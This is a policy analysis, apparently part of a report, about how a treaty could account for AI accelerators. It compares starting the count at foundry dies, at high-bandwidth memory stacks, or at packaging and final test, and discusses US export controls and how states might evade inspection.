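An account of every advanced die would have done better, because it would have recorded a shipment of millions of dies to Sophgo, and Sophgo or its packaging company would have had to record a matching receipt. Inspectors could then have asked to see the dies or the Sophgo products that contained them. But Sophgo is in China, and if China had not joined the agreement, inspectors could not have traced the dies past the border. They would have known only how many advanced dies had entered a country outside the system, which is roughly what the IAEA learns from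 reports of concentrate exports. That count would have been useful, but it would not have shown that Huawei had the dies.

### Presuming that a die is for AI

In January 2025, the department responded by reversing the burden of proof. Under what the industry calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a foundry or packaging company that wanted to export an advanced logic chip, or transfer it within a country, had to presume that the chip was a controlled AI chip for data centres. Unless the company could overcome that presumption, it needed a licence for any destination. The legal test for such a chip is a performance score, calculated by multiplying the operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that can do 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is enough to meet the test. A score of 1,600 is also enough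 if the chip's performance is high enough for its area.

The January 2025 text gave it three ways to do so:

- **The designer vouches for the chip.** A datasheet showing performance below the limits was enough if it came from an "approved" designer, one of 33 companies on a list that included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. An "authorised" designer could also provide one. This meant a company with its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, with no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, that had agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to the government.
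- **The foundry packages the die itself.** It had to do this outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package was under the transistor limit.
- **An approved packaging company does the packaging.** It made the same attestation. The list had 24 names, among them Amkor, ASE and TSMC.

The transistor limit was 30 billion for any package. For packages without HBM, it would rise to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028, and one paragraph has "below" where only "above" makes sense.) The company estimates the count by multiplying the area of each advanced die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for the dies in the package. This tends to overstate the total, so in borderline cases the company can run design software on the layout file instead.

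This would have hindered Sophgo, which as a Chinese company could be neither approved nor authorised. Because its dies also left TSMC unpackaged, TSMC would have needed a licence unless an approved packaging company vouched for the finished product. A front company in a third country with a clean ownership record would have been harder to stop.

To help with such cases, foundries had to report to the government every quarter on each authorised designer for which they made chips that were controlled or presumed to be. Each report named the designer and the products, and gave the quantity sold. It also included a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether it lacked a website, was ordering more than a firm of its size should need, or was paying too much.

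These reports would leave a large gap in a chip account, because foundries do not have to file them for approved designers. The reports therefore omit Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which together design most of the hardware that parties to an AI agreement would want to count. The omission makes sense for export control, where the concern is unknown customers. The reports also cover only sales, not wafer starts, stocks or scrap.

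The presumption itself is worth copying. A treaty could count every die from an advanced line until someone credible has shown that it isn't for AI. Inspectors would then no longer have to recognise an AI die on sight. The presumption does burden chips that aren't for AI, as chipmakers were quick to point out.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked the department to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. Because someone could join many small dies together, it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent such as die-to-die connections. That seems reasonable, and a treaty could probably adopt a similar exemption.

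Its request on multi-project wafers needs more care. Several customers share the cost of making prototypes on these wafers, typically a few hundred dies of each design per batch. The wafers are hard to record in an account that lists one design per wafer, and the association argued that the volumes are too small to matter for AI. If the government insisted on a limit, it suggested 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. But a customer could book many runs, and twenty would release 12,000 dies, enough for 6,000 accelerators with two dies each. A chip rule would have to add up the runs over a year, as the IAEA does with uranium shipments.

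The association also wanted to exempt test chips, which a foundry makes to check its own process and may send out for packaging and then get back. Since the chips come back, an account could easily record the round trip. Another request concerned dummy transistors, which do no computing and are included to keep the surface even during manufacturing. The rule didn't specify whether they counted towards the 30 billion.

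The association's strongest objection was about timing. If the designer was neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needed the packaging company's attestation before it could ship the wafers. The package didn't exist at that point, so the packaging company could not "provide an accurate attestation" about it, and needed technical details from the foundry even to describe what it planned to make. The association asked the government to drop the requirement when the foundry was shipping to an approved company. For accountancy, it would be better to keep the early declaration, mark it as provisional and compare it with the finished package. This means the account can't establish at the foundry which dies are for AI, so it has to include all of them until they are packaged.

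The due diligence rule survived a change of administration, with some confusion about its status. Its worldwide licence requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate measure that the government said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In his August 2026 letter, Moolenaar warned that foundries might conclude that the due diligence rule had lapsed too, although as far as his committee knew, TSMC and others were still following it. The law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also describes the rule as still in effect.

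Authorised status was due to become temporary after 13 April 2026, lasting only 180 days from the date a designer applied for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April cutoff to 31 December. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that this preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries.

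In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and gave designers in places that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change took effect on 19 November and affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Those designers had depended on the two packaging routes, so the government now seems to put less trust in a packager's word when it doesn't know the designer.

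### Inspection and trade secrets

A treaty could not rely on a list of trusted American and allied companies, because rival states would not accept the list and would want their own inspectors to check the foundry.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), a study from Oxford, surveys the techniques for verifying chip production, from design through manufacturing. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. The study covers hardware integrity, including whether somebody has tampered with a chip. This is harder to verify than the number of dies that left a plant, because counting dies doesn't require an inspector to find a few malicious transistors among billions.

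The advice on layers applies well here. Inspectors could compare wafer starts with machine logs, and shipments with receipts. To check the identity of a die, they could cut through a few samples and compare the structures with the declared design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such cross-sections, along with inspections and inconsistencies in a registry, among the ways to detect a state that has interfered with its own chips. The aim there, as in IAEA safeguards, is to make cheating leave evidence, since nobody can make it impossible. The advice to concentrate on the most critical chips is harder to apply at a foundry, because someone would first have to identify them.

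Trade secrets are an obstacle at nearly every layer. Competitors can judge how good a foundry's process is from its yield, but an inspector needs the same number to judge whether the reported amount of scrap is plausible. Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing* reports that chip companies increasingly need to share data to improve yields, but want assurances that it won't leak. They would be more reluctant to share it with a foreign inspectorate than with the business partners the article discusses. Wafer starts by customer are also sensitive, because they would reveal how many phones Apple expects to sell months before it sells them.

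The design files are probably the worst case. If a contract can stop a foundry from analysing a customer's layout, the customer is unlikely to accept an inspector from a rival state. Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral third-party authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing.

One such method would be a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A neutral reviewer would examine each new layout once, decide whether it was for AI and register its fingerprint. Inspectors could then check that the foundry was using a registered file without opening it. They would still need to sample some dies, since the fingerprint identifies the file and not the silicon. The method would also depend on the first review, because even a trivial edit produces a new fingerprint. In the Sophgo case, the reviewer would have had to recognise a data-centre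 processor from an unfamiliar layout submitted by a little-known company.

That review is feasible for a few hundred large designs but would be much harder for every chip on every advanced line, which is another reason to exempt small chips.

### Hidden lines, false scrap and older chips

An undeclared production line would be outside the account from the start. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes surveillance to detect the construction of new fabs, together with controls on key equipment and materials such as silicon wafers and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only one company, ASML, makes EUV machines, so tracking them should be manageable. But older lithography machines can also make chips below the 16-nanometre line, and tracking EUV machines alone would miss a plant that used them. (China's foundries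 are a separate problem if China stays outside the agreement, since it would then have nothing to declare.)

A state would struggle to keep a new leading-edge fab secret, because the building is enormous and uses a great deal of power. It would be easier to run undeclared wafers through a declared plant, which already has the machines and the staff. To detect this, inspectors would have to check the machine logs and deliveries of blank wafers. They would also need to know the plant's real capacity, which the operator has reason to understate.

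Reporting good dies as scrap would take even less effort. On the line with 234,000 dies a month, falsely rejecting 1% of them would free 2,340 dies a month, enough for 1,170 accelerators with two dies each. Yields vary by more than that for innocent reasons, so the reported yield alone would not look suspicious. Retesting a sample of the rejects and watching the foundry destroy the rest would be tedious, but much easier than arguing about what the yield should have been.

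Older nodes are different because using them to avoid the account would be legal. An account that began with advanced lines would not include a chip made with flat transistors on a 28-nanometre line. The US rule has the same limit. It still controls a chip from an older process if the performance score is high enough, but the foundry does not have to presume that the chip is controlled, and the transistor count for a package excludes dies from older processes. In theory, a designer could fill a package with these dies and report a count of zero.

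This is probably the least serious gap at present. MIRI notes that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and designers pay for newer processes because older ones need more silicon and electricity for the same computation. A state that could not get anything better might accept this inefficiency. The drafters could move the line back to 28 nanometres, but they would then have to include many more plants, most of which make chips for products such as cars and household appliances.

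## Starting at high-bandwidth memory

A foundry can't easily tell which of its dies will end up in AI hardware. The makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hardly have this problem, because AI companies buy nearly all of it. If accounting began with HBM, inspectors wouldn't have to track phone and PC chips. But HBM only stores data. Inspectors who knew exactly how many stacks a country had still couldn't tell how much computing it could do, or even how many accelerators it had.

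### What goes into a stack, and why accelerators need it

The maker wires the memory dies in a stack together by cutting thousands of tiny holes through each die and filling them with metal. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals up and down the stack, which is usually eight or twelve dies high. A base die underneath connects the memory dies to the processor.

The base die is itself becoming an advanced chip. Samsung makes its base die for HBM4, the newest generation, on its own 4-nanometre process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, inews24). SK Hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC. A foundry account with a 16/14-nanometre threshold would therefore include these dies, although they do no AI computation.

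Accelerators need HBM for its bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to and from the processor each second. For each piece of text it produces, a language model has to fetch from memory a large part of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A B300 can read about 8,000 gigabytes (GB) a second, so if a model needs 80 GB of weights for every step, the memory allows at most 100 steps a second. Memory with a fifth of the bandwidth would allow 20, however fast the logic dies were. Operators can use each reading of the weights to serve many users, which helps a lot, but memory is still often the limit. With slow memory, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Few buyers would accept that in an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

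In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The total exceeds 100% because of rounding.) Samsung's share was 15% a year earlier, so shares can change quickly, but the list of companies has stayed the same. An inspectorate would have to deal with three firms, apart from Chinese makers, which are trying to build their own production.

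### From the memory maker to the packaging plant

Full accountancy could begin when a stack passes the memory maker's final test. By then the maker has thrown out the failures, and the stack is a single object that nobody will divide. The maker would record the stack's serial number and capacity, and later the packaging plant it shipped the stack to. The plant would record the stack's arrival and, after joining it to logic dies, the identifying number of the package that contained it.

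Suppose a packaging plant with an empty storeroom receives 50,000 stacks. It uses 48,000 of them in 6,000 working B300s and loses another 800 in 100 packages that fail. The storeroom should then hold 1,200. Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows for such losses in its estimates, because a failed packaging attempt can ruin the memory as well as the logic dies. As with rejected dies, inspectors would need to check the scrap, here by counting the stacks in the failed packages.

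The owner of an HBM stack is often not the company that holds it. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials on its books in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the part for data-centre products was mainly HBM waiting for packaging. An account based on ownership would assign these stacks to Nvidia in California, even if they were in Taiwan. The accounts should record stacks by physical location, as nuclear accounts do for nuclear material.

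Wherever the accounting starts, the first entry has no earlier record to match, but base dies offer a good check on high-bandwidth memory because every stack needs exactly one. If TSMC ships a million base dies to SK Hynix, SK Hynix should be able to show stacks, rejects and unused base dies that total a million. The check is weaker for Samsung, which makes its own base dies and would control both counts.

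Customs records could also help inspectors track HBM. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used South Korea's regional export statistics to estimate HBM sales for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein could separate the two companies because they ship from different provinces. The data also showed that 22% of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia, so an inspector could ask which plants there had received them.

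However, these statistics measure money and weight. In September, Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, but this did not mean that its HBM was four times as expensive. Customs data might show that a million stacks were missing from the declarations, but probably not that a thousand were.

### How HBM does on the five tests

The strongest argument for starting at high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is that it can be recognised. An engineer can identify a stack by its layers and its dense grid of contacts, and US export law sets a numerical threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines HBM as any stack with a "memory bandwidth density", or bandwidth divided by area, above 2 GB per second per square millimetre.

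A recent HBM3E stack moves about 1,200 GB a second and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, which gives it a bandwidth density of about 10 GB a second per square millimetre. A fast graphics-memory chip, of the kind used in gaming cards, moves about 112 GB a second and comes in a package of 168 square millimetres, for a density of about 0.7. The gap is wide enough that few products should cause disputes. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose density over plain bandwidth so that a designer could not avoid the definition by using more, smaller stacks. The definition also covers stacks that don't follow the industry's HBM standards, a feature worth copying in a treaty.

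HBM is also far more specific to AI than logic wafers are. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the HBM supply by value in 2025, compared with about a ninth of leading-edge wafer capacity. Some of the rest goes to other AI companies and to supercomputers. A little may go into consumer electronics, which the US rule allows for, but an inspector who treated every stack as AI hardware would rarely be wrong.

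To use stolen HBM stacks, a thief needs logic dies and a packaging line to join the two. Epoch AI puts packaging about eight weeks before the sale of a finished accelerator. For most states, the logic dies would be the hard part to obtain, but Huawei had obtained millions of them from TSMC through Sophgo, and Epoch AI now considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. A truckload of stolen stacks would supply what such a company lacks, and inspectors would have weeks rather than months to find it.

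On the other hand, an account of HBM stacks might have drawn attention to the Sophgo dies earlier. Huawei had been getting most of its HBM from Samsung, according to CSIS, so stacks were flowing into China in quantities that made sense only if somebody there had a large supply of logic dies to go with them. Inspectors could not have learned from the stack count where the dies came from, but they would have had a reason to ask.

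An HBM stack is easier to identify permanently than a bare die. The HBM standards from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, already provide for an electronic record inside each stack with the maker, date of manufacture and serial number, and packaging doesn't erase it. The record is harder to read after packaging, because the test equipment has to go through the processor and an inspector would need the designer's cooperation or software. Manufacturers could solve this by recording the stack numbers at packaging and printing only the package number on the outside. Inspectors would then read the electronic records of a small sample.

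The remaining consideration is coverage. Starting at HBM would cover the most powerful accelerators well but some others poorly. The Bureau of Industry and Security found HBM in "almost all" advanced chips for AI data centres, but the exceptions include some substantial products.

### How many accelerators a stack count allows

If inspectors know the number of stacks and the model of accelerator, they can divide one by the other to get an upper limit. Designers use different numbers of stacks, so the result depends heavily on the model:

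| Accelerator | Stacks in each | Most that 48,000 stacks could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia B300 or Rubin | 8 | 6,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 4,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. That is enough for at most 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, or 1.75 million with four. The true number would be lower in either case, because some stacks fail, stay in storage or go into other products.

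A limit on the number of accelerators that holds for every possible design must assume the fewest stacks any accelerator needs. Some small accelerators need only one or two, which would raise the limit to several million and make it nearly useless. So the stack count has to be combined with another record showing which models the packaging plant was making.

The limit also covers only the number of accelerators, not their computing power. An H100 has five working stacks and a B300 has eight, but the B300 does more than twice as much computation on 8-bit numbers. A state that replaced its logic dies with better ones could get more computing out of the same memory without changing the stack account.

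### The US control of December 2024

The United States already restricts trade in HBM, and one part of its rule works much like a small stack account. Since 2 December 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send HBM to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applies to SK Hynix and Samsung because they use American tools in their factories. According to the law firm Covington, the government will normally approve shipments to foreign-owned companies operating in those countries and refuse the rest.

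Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM control. An estimated 7 million Samsung stacks went to China that month, so the grace period evidently gave customers enough time to stockpile.

The control covers memory with bandwidth above 2 GB per second per square millimetre, but a licence exception is available below 3.3. According to CSIS, this lets through HBM2, which dates from 2016, and stops all later generations. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the conditions in *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of mostly allied countries, with no parent company in China or another embargoed country. The designer of the finished component must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging site. Distributors and other middlemen are not allowed,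 except for a freight or customs agent that the packaging site has hired. The memory may not go to a site in an embargoed country that also produces advanced chips, and the finished component must generally stay below the US limits for AI chips.

If the packaging site belongs to an American or allied company, the site confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the right designer. Any other site must return the finished components to the exporter, which compares the number of stacks in them with the number it sent out. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it delivers the components or sends more memory to that site or designer. If it can't, it must report the case to the government within 60 days, with the quantities, the shipment date and the name of the packaging site.

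This is a useful precedent because it shows that companies can match individual stacks across a border. The tolerance is too generous for a treaty, though. A site that received 50,000 stacks could return components with 500 stacks missing, enough memory for 62 B300s, without raising an alarm. Stacks are separate items, so the accounts should aim for a difference of zero.

The 1% limit can also cause false alarms. The packaging plant in the earlier example lost 800 of its 50,000 stacks, or 1.6%, through ordinary failures. Because those stacks could not come back in finished components, the comparison would raise an alarm even if the plant had been completely honest. A treaty could avoid this by giving scrap its own entry, with the failed packages as evidence. (The US government expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year, but the exception covers only old kinds of HBM.)

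Another limit of the control matters more for accountancy. The control covers HBM shipped on its own or with a logic die that only manages the memory, but not HBM packaged with a processor in a component whose main function is processing. Such a component may still need a licence if its processor is powerful enough, and the Bureau of Industry and Security considered the rules for finished products sufficient. *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published by The Information in November 2026, reports that smugglers have exploited this exclusion.

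A treaty that closed the entry for each stack at packaging would have the same weakness. The IAEA keeps uranium on its books after it becomes part of a fuel assembly, and the chip accounts should treat HBM the same way when it becomes part of a package. For a B300, the packaging plant should link the eight stack numbers to the package number and keep all eight entries open. Every later transfer of the package would then also count as a transfer of its memory.

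This should apply to every package that contains HBM, regardless of the processor's performance. A performance threshold would leave memory unaccounted for whenever a plant packaged it with a processor below the threshold. Covering every package would include some networking chips and other specialised components, but so little HBM goes into these products that the extra work would be modest.

The US government has kept HBM as a separate category. Its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies to AI chips and the computers that contain them but not to HBM on its own, according to Morrison Foerster. That makes sense for a rule about how data centres are used, because HBM is of no use there by itself.

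### Accelerators without HBM

An account that began with HBM would miss some AI hardware, including chips that use graphics memory, which is slower but cheaper and much easier to buy. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, on sale in 2026, has 96 GB of graphics memory with a bandwidth of about 1,600 GB a second, a fifth of the B300's. It can do roughly a thousand trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half as many as an H100. This gives it a score of around 8,000 on the US performance test, well above the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip needs a licence.

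Ten thousand of these cards would therefore do about as much arithmetic as one of the 5,000-H100 sites that Scher and Thiergart worried about, without using any HBM. They would be worse at training large models because they lack the fast direct links that connect Nvidia's top accelerators. But they can be adequate for running a medium-sized model, as can the gaming cards that workshops rebuild for servers.

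Designers may also choose graphics memory for work that doesn't need much bandwidth. When a language model processes a long document, it can take in many words at once, so the chip does a lot of computation each time it reads the weights from memory. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX for this task, with 128 GB of graphics memory and up to 30,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. On paper, that is faster than a B300. The product may never sell in large numbers, but a state that wanted to keep its chips out of the accounts could have a similar one designed.

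The other group keeps its working memory on the logic die. This memory is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, announced in March 2026, has about 500 MB of memory and can do about 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A rack of 256 has 128 GB, less than half as much as a single B300. Nvidia intends these racks to work alongside Rubin accelerators, which do have HBM, so counting the stacks would still cover part of such a system.

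Cerebras, an American chip company, goes further and makes a single processor out of a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of memory on the chip itself and an advertised peak of 125,000 trillion operations a second. That figure appears to assume the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so its ordinary speed is considerably lower. Even so, one WSE-3 does the work of many H100s. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing over several years. That is enough electricity for about 600,000 H100s, at 6 megawatts for every 5,000.

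The gap is too large to ignore, even though HBM accelerators still do most of the world's AI computing and nearly all of the largest training runs. It is likely to grow, at least for running models. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading designers' chips. Designers therefore already have good commercial reasons to look for alternatives to HBM, and an agreement that counted only HBM would give some of their customers another reason to want them.

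The WSE-3 would be fairly easy to add to the accounts. Each one fills a wafer, so the foundry could easily tell it from a phone chip, and only one company sells it. Accelerators that use graphics memory are harder to add because the same memory goes into millions of gaming cards, and counting it would bring back the irrelevant items that starting at HBM excludes. Inspectors would do better to count these accelerators as finished components, when someone can test their speed.

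## Starting at packaging and final test

A packaging plant combines logic dies and memory stacks into accelerators. Before this stage, an inspector can count the parts but can't tell how much computing they will provide, because that depends on which parts the plant joins. Afterwards, each accelerator is a single object that test equipment can switch on and measure. An account that began here would have an obvious unit, one accelerator, but it would not record what happened to the dies before they reached the plant.

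### From tested dies to one component

In TSMC's CoWoS method, the plant starts with finished memory stacks, logic dies that have passed wafer test, and a wafer's worth of interposers, the wiring layers that will connect the dies and stacks. The original version uses silicon for the whole interposer. A newer version, CoWoS-L, uses organic material with small silicon bridges where the connections must be densest, which allows larger packages.

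A machine places the dies and the stacks on the interposer wafer and bonds them to it with thousands of tiny solder bumps. The plant fills the gaps with resin, encases the parts and cuts the wafer into separate modules. It then mounts each module on a substrate and adds a lid or a stiffening frame, along with the contacts that will connect it to a circuit board.

The size of the package determines how many fit on a wafer. As 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports, TSMC now mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. One exposure covers about 860 square millimetres, so roughly ten of the current packages fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. A plant that used 1,000 interposer wafers should therefore have about 10,000 packages to show for them. (TSMC is also working on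 a method that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, so a treaty should avoid defining the stage by its wafers.)

The plant should open an entry for each accelerator when it bonds the dies to the memory. If it waited until the accelerator had passed its final test, it could report good accelerators as failures and keep them out of the books. False scrap is harder to hide here than at a foundry because so few packages fail. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the failure rate below 2%, so a plant that bonded 10,000 packages should have fewer than 200 failures, and inspectors could ask to see every one.

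Newer plants will probably do worse at first. The website Live in the Future puts the yield of Intel's competing method, EMIB, at roughly 90% in trials, which would mean 1,000 failures in the same batch. But any commercial plant has good reason to keep track of failed packages, because the memory and logic dies in each one are worth about five times as much as the packaging, by Epoch AI's estimates of component costs at the end of 2025.

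### What final test measures

In final test, a machine clamps the package into a socket and can measure how many operations the accelerator performs each second and how quickly it reads its memory. Wafer test can't measure either for the finished accelerator, because the die has no HBM yet and may later be packaged with other dies.

Test results differ even between accelerators of the same design. The H100's logic die is designed with 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells one version with 132 of them switched on and a cheaper one with 114. The accounts could record each accelerator's measured performance next to its serial number. Parties to an agreement limiting total computing capacity could then convert the entries into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. On 8-bit arithmetic, 6,000 B300s would count as more than 12,000 H100-equivalents.

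A plant could cheat by recording a fast accelerator as a slow one, so inspectors would have to retest a sample. They would also need to know whether any performance limit was permanent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed licensing scheme in which an accelerator drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If a manufacturer applied such a lock before final test and removed it after delivery, the test would miss 99% of the accelerator's capacity. The books should therefore record what the hardware can do with every reversible lock removed.

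The testing machines also provide a check on the number of accelerators. AI chips take longer to test than they used to, according to a 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9, and this limits test capacity as well as packaging capacity. Suppose each accelerator occupies a socket for two hours. A plant with 100 sockets can then test 1,200 a day. If it keeps every socket busy but declares only 800 accelerators, it would have to explain the difference. It could test the extra accelerators elsewhere, but it would then have to hide a second site.

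### Giving each accelerator an identity

Manufacturers can identify an accelerator in several ways, and these differ mainly in who could forge them:

| Identity | When it originates | How an inspector checks it | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fused into the die | Usually at wafer test | Reads it electronically | Firmware that reports a false code, or two dies with the same code |
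| Mark on the package | After sealing | Reads or scans it | Grinding off the mark or swapping the lid |
| Secret key in the die | During manufacture, usually at a test step | Sends a random number and checks the signed reply | Extracting the key, or keeping a copy of it |
| Physical fingerprint | During fabrication; a tester records it later | Measures the die's response again | Imitating the response |

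The code in the die matters most for linking the accounts to earlier stages. It can identify the die's wafer and its position there, and it stays readable after packaging. A B300's entry should therefore list the codes of both logic dies next to its stack and package numbers. Inspectors would have to read the codes in a sample of accelerators, because anyone with a laser marker can print a new number on a lid.

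A code is only a number, so a fake chip can carry the same one. A secret key is harder to copy because the chip can sign replies with the key without revealing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture. The chip uses them to check that its firmware is genuine and to sign reports about its own state. Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and they don't protect the chip against someone who physically attacks it.

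The fourth method, a physical unclonable function, uses tiny manufacturing variations that make each die respond slightly differently to the same signal. Nobody has to write a number on the die, but the method's security and practicality still need research.

How much tampering these identities must withstand depends on the attacker. A company trying to avoid fees would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware can largely prevent. A well-funded group could infer a key from the chip's power use, or disturb the voltage while the chip checks a licence. A state could open the package and probe or edit the circuits, but only one chip at a time, which is hardly practical for thousands. According to the study, a more serious danger is that a state might compromise a whole production run during design, fabrication or packaging.

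This makes the moment when the plant writes the key important for accountancy. A plant could give two accelerators the same key and declare only one. The declared one could sit in a data centre and answer every remote check correctly while the other is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts it can fake the location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also calls for stronger protection against tampering, potentially including tampering by states. Chips that generate their keys internally would remove the easiest way to give two chips the same key. Inspectors could also watch the plant register the keys, but they would still have to count accelerators in person.

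These identities can't reveal an accelerator that nobody has recorded. But if an inspector happened to find even one accelerator with an unregistered die code, the inspector could use the code to trace the die to its wafer and identify which other dies to look for.

### Where the packaging happens

TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity. Its advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan, including at Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a figure between the two for 2027. At ten packages per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.3 million large accelerators.

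Packaging is still a bottleneck. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei described capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was still short in September. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, which TSMC had not confirmed, that the company might raise its packaging prices by up to a fifth. Packaging was the first major bottleneck in Epoch AI's data, in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM has since become at least as scarce.

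While capacity is this short, a plant that packaged undeclared accelerators on a declared line would probably have to turn away a paying customer. But the shortage also spreads the work to more plants. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging companies are expanding. The largest are ASE, in Taiwan, and Amkor, which has a major plant in South Korea and is building one in Arizona. Intel is expanding its sites in Penang, Malaysia, and Rio Rancho, New Mexico. Live in the Future estimates that Intel's EMIB capacity in 2026 is at most about an eighth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

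TSMC's Wei welcomed the newest version of Intel's method because customers who can get their dies packaged elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC. With more packaging done elsewhere, more dies would travel between companies and countries before an account that began at packaging recorded them. Dies already cross the Pacific in both directions. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, but AsiaAI.FYI notes that some wafers from its Arizona foundry may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

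### Is packaging the equivalent of uranium conversion?

Full nuclear accounting traditionally began with the product of uranium conversion plants, and packaging has a similar place in the chip supply chain. Both stages have few plants, and their products are much easier to define than their inputs. However, an operator at either stage could process undeclared material and the accounts would still balance.

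Chips at packaging are easier to recognize than uranium at conversion. An inspector can see that a package contains logic and memory, and a tester can measure its speed, whereas confirming that uranium is pure takes a laboratory. Packaged chips are also much easier to identify later, because an accelerator keeps its die codes for life, while uranium hexafluoride is a bulk material with no serial number.

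Relevance is also good if the rule covers the right kind of packaging. Nearly every chip needs a package, but O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced as of 2023 were AI chips for data centres. CoWoS lines are far more specialised, though this may change. According to RYT9, makers of server processors now want CoWoS capacity too. Those processors would be easy to exempt after final test, when their performance is known.

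The comparison with natural uranium fails because an accelerator is almost ready to use when it leaves final test. The IAEA can take a year to detect a diversion of natural uranium, but the accelerator needs only a board, power and cooling. A state in a hurry could presumably have it running in less than the eight weeks that usually pass between packaging and sale. Separated plutonium is a better comparison, and the IAEA's goal is to detect its diversion within a month. Inspectors at packaging plants would therefore have to visit often or rely on continuous monitoring.

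Coverage is the hardest criterion for packaging to meet, because chips could be packaged in secret plants or designed not to need CoWoS. Conversion lost coverage in much the same way.

### Dies in storage and chips that avoid CoWoS

Dies normally wait about two months before packaging. A designer that packaged 500,000 accelerators a month, each with two logic dies, would therefore have about two million dies waiting at any time, enough for a million accelerators. An account that starts at packaging would include none of them, even if everyone was honest.

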